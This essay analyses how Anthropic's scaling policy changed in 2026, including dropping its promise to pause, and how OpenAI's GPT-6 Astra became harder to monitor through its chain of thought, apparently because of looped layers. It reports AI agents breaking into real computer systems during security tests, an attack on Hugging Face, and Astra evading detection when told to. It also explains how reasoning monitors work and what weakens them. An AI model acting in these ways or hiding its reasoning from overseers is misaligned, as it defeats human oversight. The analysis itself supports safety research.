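The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures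 to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) lists the versions and their main changes on its website:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New thresholds, more flexible testing, and tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating junior AI research and for dramatically speeding up AI progress |
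| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the trust that oversees the company |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations after missing a deadline. When it introduced version 2.0, it admitted that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and said the longer interval would prevent rushed work. The reason is sensible and the delay was trivial, but a company that relaxes a rule whenever it falls short could break an important one without realizing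 it.

Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. The new method allows for better evidence, but it also leaves more to executives' judgment after they see the results, when they have the most reason to want a reassuring answer.

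The promise first had a serious effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. These are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, and to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. It applied the protections as a precaution, though it could not show for certain that its models had crossed the threshold for them. OpenAI's leaders had failed to act on an uncertain warning a month earlier.

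The same month, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard. Version 2.1 did not require ASL-3 security to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change is much smaller than giving up the standard, but its timing fits the pattern in the example, because the company adjusted the rule just before it was due to apply.

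Anthropic also failed to carry out its decision fully. It left the classifiers off for conversations between its models and contractors until April 2026, and ran 133 million such conversations in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was probably less dangerous than the same gap in the public product would have been, because a company can trace its contractors more easily than anonymous customers. Still, it lasted 11 months under a policy meant to ensure that such protections were in place.

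### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating junior AI research. It added that this was becoming harder to establish and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

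- Anthropic is well ahead: it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Every competitor is careful: Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have made them safe. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

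Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic can still pause in such a race but no longer promises to. That is when pausing would set a developer back the most, and when people who worry about competition would most like somebody to slow down.

The company accepted new duties in return. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In some cases an outside expert must review the report. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. But if their argument depends heavily on the danger that other companies create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also approve it.

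These duties make it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic thinks about a danger, but they do not require the company to stop. A Risk Report could accurately describe a serious risk and then explain why Anthropic is going ahead.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post on the day it took effect. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

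Governments had moved slowly too, and become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Some protections that Anthropic expected to need at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It preferred to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

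Anthropic's main argument for removing the promise was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It argued that the world might then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued.

An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each have half the market. The chance of disaster would be 2 per cent if everyone used the careful developer's model and 6 per cent if everyone used the careless one's. With customers evenly split, the chance is about 4 per cent. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers switch to the careless one, the chance rises to 6 per cent.

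But suppose the careless developer cuts corners mainly because its rival is so close, and would use the extra time to halve its own risk. The pause would then lower the chance of disaster to 3 per cent. The case for continuing therefore depends on how competitors react, which nobody knows in advance.

The effect of a pause also depends on the kind of danger. A model that sabotages research inside the company that built it can do harm even if it has no customers. If the two developers' models create separate risks of 2 and 6 per cent in this way, the total risk is about 8 per cent, and a pause by the careful developer lowers it to 6 per cent. Anthropic could answer that it would lose influence over the remaining risk if it paused, but it could no longer argue that its customers would move to a more dangerous model.

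### Objections to dropping the promise

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, has criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow or stop development on its own when it can't provide enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes Amodei's reply, which listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including backing a California safety law, aggressively filtering out biological information, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up profit for its principles, but they don't replace a rule about when to stop.

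Anthropic argues that one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at the highest levels, and says it recognised this from the beginning. Its original policy was to pause in that case. A developer that can build its safeguards on time doesn't need a promise to pause, so the difficulty of building them is a reason to keep the promise. That difficulty would justify dropping the promise only if a pause by one company would do more harm than good.

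The vagueness of the thresholds is also a weak reason for removing the promise. It explains why Anthropic struggled to convince governments, but the company could have kept handling the uncertainty as it did in May 2025, when it assumed the worst and added protections.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the promise was never absolute. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might relax key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. People who thought Anthropic could not change the promise had misunderstood the text. This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means that the promise was weakest when competitors were close, even before version 3.0.

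Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first RSP, which is some evidence that competitors respond to its example. If they copied the promise to pause, they may also drop it now that Anthropic has.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has had its own exception since April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

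On paper, OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requirements remain in force until a competitor releases a dangerous system. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it will stay ahead or strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so the duty can lapse without a competitor releasing anything.

In the earlier example of a developer with a rival one month behind, a clause like OpenAI's would make the developer keep waiting until the rival launched, while a clause like Anthropic's would let it go ahead at once. But a rule that loosens after a competitor's launch makes that launch more dangerous, because one careless company can lower the standard for others. OpenAI, like Anthropic, decides for itself whether its conditions hold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to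 Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic has continued to interrupt its work since it dropped the commitment to pause. It reportedly also reversed three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, the same month it dropped the commitment. This was a real correction, but a small one for a model that takes months to build.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' protections against hacking for the tests, and an outside testing firm had connected the models to the internet by mistake. In a congressional letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic already had the evidence in its records but did not begin to search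 them until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, argued that the company's models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret and that the expected harm from their known bad tendencies was low. It raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones with aims nobody intended) from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the 186-page document. OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work four days later.

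On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described more limited pauses. The company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, had stopped using some of the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the outside tests would restart under new rules and that 150 product engineers would work mainly on security.

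These pauses are consistent with the statement of 14 August, because Anthropic had stopped particular activities, not the development of its models. But its confidence in mid-August now looks too high. In a later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't complete without breaking the rules. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour. Permanently removing an environment abandons part of the training, though a small and replaceable part.

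The new tests should catch a repeat of the same failure. They may help less with a different one, and Anthropic says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release.

### Before and after the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. Few such companies have gone public, none of them nearly as large. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect the listing to test the company's commitment to safety.

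Nine days before the listing, Anthropic revised the document that described the company to investors, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. It now wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the revision, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company.

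ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) had reported similar evidence from outside the company. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Under the old promise, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model past such a threshold without the required safeguards. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold leads to measures such as complete records of AI development and closer checks on how models behave, but Anthropic has to delay only in the two situations described above. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it was well ahead. Anthropic dropped the promise in February and announced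 in November that it had met the threshold.

The day before the listing, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build better AI. According to the AI-written summary in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that such AI was the company's competitive advantage. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

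On 30 November, Amodei announced the longest delay so far. Anthropic would put off pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

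UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also stopped at one of the cheapest moments, before it had spent money on pretraining. But six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of a few months, and if Anthropic now works twice as fast as it did a year ago, it is giving up about 12 weeks of progress at last year's pace.

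### Would Anthropic accept an expensive pause?

The events of 2026 can be read as showing that Anthropic never needed its promise to pause. It paused some training in the summer and delayed a major model in the autumn, although nothing in its policy clearly required either. A company whose leaders take danger seriously may respond better by using discretion than by following a rule written years earlier for a different technology. The old rule also missed an important problem. Anthropic had designed its tests around dangerous capabilities, and they did not reveal how its models would behave in a badly configured test.

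The other reading is that Anthropic pauses only when doing so doesn't threaten its competitive position. It gave up three days of one model's training, then several weeks of certain tasks, then at least six weeks before an expensive training run. It seems to have kept its place among the leading companies after each pause. In the worked example, a developer that would break its promise in a close race behaves the same way, accepting a loss of 6 but refusing a loss of 46.

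The record doesn't show which reading is right, because small pauses are expected under both. It also doesn't show that the old promise would have worked better, since Anthropic has said that it could introduce the ASL-3 protections "at reasonable costs". Anthropic did not face a case under either policy in which stopping would clearly have let a competitor take the lead.

The promise may have been useful even if Anthropic would have broken it in an emergency. Anthropic says the need to meet the ASL-3 standard drove it to build better classifiers. The goals in its new roadmap are supposed to create the same pressure without the threat of a pause. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met at least one of these goals almost three months early, in October 2026, when it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. But Anthropic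 chose the goal and assessed the result itself, and missing the deadline would not have stopped a launch.

Amodei's recent statements are also less definite than the promise they replace. On the day of the listing, he pledged to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. In his November essay, he called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He did not say in either statement what finding would change his mind, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether he has kept his word.

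He has made one commitment that they can check more easily: Anthropic will extend the current delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If a competitor releases a much stronger model around then and Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready, an extension would hurt its business far more than any pause it has accepted so far.

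## OpenAI's use of a less readable architecture in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's most capable public model and the first it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. Two days earlier, a news report claimed that Astra's architecture let it do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a paper in 2025 about why developers should protect written reasoning. Unlike the people who tested the GPT-4o update, who could say only that something felt off, OpenAI's leaders knew the objection in detail long before the release.

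### Why developers read a model's reasoning

A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters the bottom layer as long lists of numbers, each layer recalculates the lists and passes them to the next, and the top layer produces the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model adds this token to the text and starts again from the bottom. The most advanced models have roughly 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

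A hundred layers of calculation are too few for a hard problem, so the model writes down intermediate results, called its chain of thought, and reads them back. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. A model might write that 5 and 5 have the right sum but a product of 25, and then try 3 and 7.

Developers adopted chains of thought to make models more capable, and found that this text also made models easier to oversee. An agent that repairs software may write down a plan to rewrite the tests before it changes any files. Inside the model's layers, the same plan would be thousands of numbers that researchers mostly can't interpret. Another AI usually reads the chains of thought, because models write far more than people could check.

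OpenAI said in 2025 that reading chains of thought had helped it catch misbehaviour while training a new model (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Investigators also relied on chains of thought after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. One investigator was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. He said the inquiry would have been much weaker if the agents had reasoned in a form nobody could read.

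A model can act for reasons that it never writes in its chain of thought. The case for relying on the chain of thought is strongest when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, because a monitor can then see at least some of any complicated plan. This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning internally between one word and the next.

### How recurrent depth works

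A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next word. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with four layers, in which the output of layer 3 returns to layer 2 twice before going on to layer 4. The layers run in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so four layers do eight layers' worth of processing.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of how far a model can think without leaving anything to read. Its opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of calculations, each depending on the one before, that does not pass through readable text. A rough version simply counts layers. If a model has L layers and runs a block of b of them k times, its depth is

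L + b(k − 1)

A 100-layer model that runs a 20-layer block four times has a depth of 100 + 20 × 3 = 160 steps. The table shows other designs built from the same 100 layers.

| Design | Steps without readable text |
|---|---|
| No loop | 100 |
| 20-layer block run 4 times | 160 |
| 20-layer block run 6 times | 200 |
| 20-layer block run 46 times | 1,000 |
| 1,000 rounds of reasoning in numbers, with no words in between | 100,000 |

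A long chain of thought does not increase the depth, because although a model that writes 5,000 words passes through its layers 5,000 times, a monitor can read the output of each pass. In the last row of the table, the model feeds the numbers from its top layer straight back to the bottom and writes nothing. Researchers call this kind of internal language "neuralese". Meta has experimented with such a design, called Coconut.

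Counting layers becomes unreliable when companies build layers differently, so Redwood Research counts basic operations that each combine two numbers. Adding up eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, and adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n, which is why logarithms appear in its estimate for a standard model:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ t + 17)

Here w is the length of the lists of numbers and t is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, w = 16,384 and t = 1,048,576, the depth is 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300. Doubling the length of the text adds about 1 per cent to the depth. The loop that turns 100 steps into 160 raises it to 14,880. Redwood found no openly published model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and said it would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that.

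Looping is attractive because it adds depth without adding weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small published model that Raschka describes, runs 22 layers twice. It does about as much computing as a model with 44 different layers but stores roughly half as many layer weights. In another study he reviews, looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation than ordinary ones to reach the same quality. The extra passes seem to help with problems that take several steps, such as mathematics, but not with remembering facts.

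Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass through the loop brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. But a 2025 research model could run its loop 8, 32 or 64 times, because its creators had varied the number during training. It had two opening layers, a loop of four and two closing layers, so it was 36 layers deep at the lowest setting and 260 at the highest. Whoever runs such a model can make its reasoning much less readable by increasing the number of loops, without training a new model.

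### What researchers had asked for

In a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers advised developers not to put training pressure on a model's chain of thought. A model penalised for writing about cheating may stop mentioning it but continue to cheat. OpenAI has since committed to avoiding such direct pressure on its most advanced models, according to Blockchain News (2026).

In July 2025, Pachocki published a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Its first author, Tomek Korbak, now works at OpenAI. They called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to measure how monitorable their models were, report the results, and weigh monitorability when choosing an architecture. They also cited a study of the technique that Astra reportedly uses. Under a European code of practice, AI developers file reports on monitorability with the European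 Union's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a framework for measuring monitorability and found that monitors caught far more misbehaviour when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its outputs. In March 2026, it added a measure of controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its chain of thought probably can't keep evidence of misbehaviour out of it.

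OpenAI had already described the danger and had tools to measure it, so the people who decided on Astra didn't have to discover the problem or hear about it from a junior tester.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. It said the effect on Astra might not be significant, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

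Pachocki replied about four hours later. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He also said the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture.

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI has conceded:

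| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | OpenAI's own published tests |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's word, with no calculation attached |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information's unnamed source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable | OpenAI researchers, according to a Fortune article |
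| Looping caused the fall in monitorability | Nobody has shown this, and OpenAI blames other causes |

Fortune's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) treats the use of looping as established. If OpenAI's researchers said they had limited looping, they also admitted to using it. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping but calls this an unconfirmed rumour, because Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's story and says it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

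The fall in monitorability is much better documented. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists it among the most important facts about the launch. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a passage stating that monitorability was "significantly lower" for most lengths of output, even for a monitor that could see everything the model wrote and did. When told to avoid detection, Astra succeeded in some tests. But OpenAI found that its monitors still caught the model when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning.

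The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra before its release. It measured how difficult a maths problem a model can solve with a 50 per cent success rate without any written reasoning, and expressed that difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent, although its control weakened over longer stretches. Its written reasoning was more compressed than before, but a reader could generally understand it.

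AISI had limited time and could not test Astra on long autonomous tasks. It made no claim about whether Astra could escape monitoring in practice, and it warned that the model might have seen some of the maths problems during training. It also found that outsiders may see even less of the model's reasoning than OpenAI does. They receive summaries of it, and in some long simulations up to 80 per cent of these were missing.

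### OpenAI's reasons for releasing it

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that Astra is safer than its predecessor despite being harder to monitor. OpenAI regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended monitoring, at considerable cost, to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. The monitors read the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

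The drop in flags is encouraging, but a fall in monitorability makes it harder to interpret. Suppose the older model misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 90. If the new model draws 45 flags, it may have misbehaved in 50 tasks and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved in 100 and been caught half as often. OpenAI would need a separate estimate of the monitor's success rate to tell which happened.

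This objection is weaker when the misbehaviour shows in the model's actions. A monitor can see that an agent deleted a file whether or not the agent wrote about it first. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *Astra is hard to monitor* that watching actions still works well. But he says that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its reasoning, and that the company should now trust this evidence less. He adds that OpenAI has no promising replacement ready if reading the reasoning stops working.

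OpenAI admitted in the system card that if later models lost as much monitorability as Astra had, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This resembles a precommitment, but OpenAI gave no figure for the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it or whether the next model has crossed it.

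### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI attributes the drop to Astra's greater intelligence. Korbak said the company did not believe that architecture changes or direct training pressure on the chain of thought had caused it, though *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI accepts that the architecture had a small effect. Korbak and his colleagues had found that, across several generations of models, the ability to control written reasoning had risen together with the ability to solve problems without it. Pachocki added that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. He also said that models have become better at thinking about their own reasoning.

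Raschka also doubts that looping causes the short notes. He argues that a more capable model makes fewer false starts, so it writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, uses 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and he doesn't think this makes Sol much harder to interpret. His argument is a good reason not to assume that looping is the cause, but short notes give a monitor less to read either way.

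Mowshowitz thinks intelligence can't explain the whole change. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to reach 5 to 9 minutes on AISI's maths test. The actual result was three to six times higher, although part of the gap may come from problems Astra had already seen. In OpenAI's March 2026 research, controllability fell during reinforcement learning in earlier models, but in Astra it rose. Something in the training or architecture seems to have changed. He lists several possibilities besides looping, including accidental pressure on the chain of thought.

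Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Pachocki's figure does not rule this out, because he compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models that are each within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth can differ by a factor of four. For example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers, GPT-5.6 Sol could have 60 and Astra 240. The real difference may be far smaller, but OpenAI would have to publish both depths to show it.

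Intelligence and architecture also overlap as explanations. Looping lets a model do more calculation before each word, so it could be one reason Astra solves harder problems without notes. To measure looping's contribution, OpenAI could train two small models that differ only in whether they loop, adjust them to perform equally well, and compare how often a monitor catches each one. Equal rates would support OpenAI's account.

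If looping caused most of the decline in monitorability, OpenAI could recover much of what was lost by abandoning the technique. If general progress caused the decline, each new model will be harder to monitor than the last, and abandoning any single design won't solve the problem. Mowshowitz therefore hopes that OpenAI is wrong to attribute the decline to general progress. If it is right, he doubts that monitoring chains of thought will remain useful for another year unless somebody finds a way to improve it.

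### A small step that others may extend

Greenblatt's first reaction to The Information's story was that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had not yet seen the system card, but he already understood that the amount of hidden reasoning was probably limited. He worried most that developers would increase it until models did nearly all their reasoning out of sight. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it could massively increase the looping. This is plausible because the 2025 research model could run its loop 8 or 64 times, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra allows it.

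Several other people who had reacted strongly became less worried after Pachocki's post. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "great news" that the increase in depth seemed minor, but he still wanted companies to go no further until they had better ways to inspect a model's internal reasoning. A researcher who posts as xuan had argued from the start that a few loops are much like a few more layers. A model that runs 90 layers twice is no deeper than one with 180 ordinary layers, and Astral Codex Ten notes that developers have been adding layers for years without protest.

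On the evidence so far, xuan's comparison is right about Astra, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI set a bad precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described the reported technique as a breach of one of the industry's few red lines. A complete ban on looping would be a simple rule, and any employee who knew the architecture could tell whether the company had broken it. A limit on depth would target the danger better, but somebody would have to choose the number, and there would always be an argument for raising it slightly.

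Everyone involved says they want to avoid a race. Whether they can avoid one depends on what a developer gains by being the first to give up readable reasoning. The table gives invented payoffs for a developer choosing between a readable design and a deeper one that nobody can read.

| | Rival stays readable | Rival goes deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays readable | 10 | 4 |
| Developer goes deeper | 8 | 5 |

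With these numbers, the developer does best by copying its rival. It has no wish to go first, since losing sight of its own model costs it more than the extra performance is worth. If q is the probability that the rival stays readable, the developer should stay readable too when

10q + 4(1 − q) > 8q + 5(1 − q)

which is true when q is above one third. A false rumour that the rival has already gone deeper could then start a race that nobody wanted. Pachocki feared this, and his colleague Micah Carroll said that such a race would be "incredibly stupid". Carroll expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because nobody wants a very capable model that can do serious harm undetected.

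If the payoff for going deeper alone were 12 instead of 8, a developer would gain by going deeper whatever its rival did, and accurate information would not be enough to stop the race. Mowshowitz's view is closer to this case. He argues that readable reasoning benefits everyone, so each company will tend to sacrifice too much of it, and that companies are unlikely to keep depth low if a higher depth works better. Nobody has published a test of many loops in a model as large as Astra, so outsiders don't know how much a developer would gain by going deeper. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique, according to third-hand coverage in Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*.

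Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to get the whole industry to adopt a standard, which he thought would take precise technical definitions as well as goodwill. Korbak also said he would love the leading companies to commit never to train a large model that can't be monitored. Pachocki has proposed common limits that outside bodies would enforce.

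### Redwood's proposal to publish the depth

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should disclose. It asks for three things:

- Depth: companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and an outside evaluator verifies the figures. They could express depth as a multiple of some published model's.
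- Monitorability: companies share their test results, and outside experts see the unredacted data, run experiments of their own and publish what they find. This would happen about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new design made a model much deeper.
- Policy: companies publish which architectures they consider dangerous, what evidence would persuade them that such an architecture is safe after all, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

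The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. The evaluator could interview employees and give them a way to report false figures, without needing to see the architecture. Redwood concedes that companies would reveal some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it.

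Redwood's suggested tests would place a model in a simulated job, give it a harmful side task, and measure how often a monitor catches it. Testers would start with simple instructions and then train the model to avoid being caught, in case it was hiding its abilities. A company that ran only the easiest version could overestimate how well its monitors work.

OpenAI has already done part of this for Astra. It published many monitorability tests, including some with unfavourable results, and let a government institute add its own. The only information it has offered on depth is one comparison by its chief scientist, which no outsider has checked. Its only policy on how much monitorability it would trade for performance is a limit mentioned in the system card but not specified.

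Google DeepMind's researchers invented the measure of depth that Redwood Research wants everyone to use. The company has also released DiffusionGemma, a model that passes unreadable numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next. Its researchers argue that they can often decode those numbers. Redwood welcomes such work but doubts that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and expects it to become less effective as models grow. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally put training pressure on its models' chains of thought, a different failure that a depth figure would not reveal.

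Depth is an imperfect guide in other ways too. A model's notes can become garbled during reinforcement learning while its depth stays the same. Redwood admits that its formula makes one published model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, look more worrying than it is. Depth also understates the danger when several agents exchange unreadable numbers. For these reasons, Redwood wants companies to report depth alongside monitorability tests.

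Publishing depths might even encourage a race. A company that learned a successful rival had doubled its model's depth would have a strong hint about what to try next. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams often take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But the leading companies learned of Astra's reported design within days, through a leak that made it sound more extreme than OpenAI says it is. When designs leak like this, a verified figure is less likely to start a race than a rumour is.

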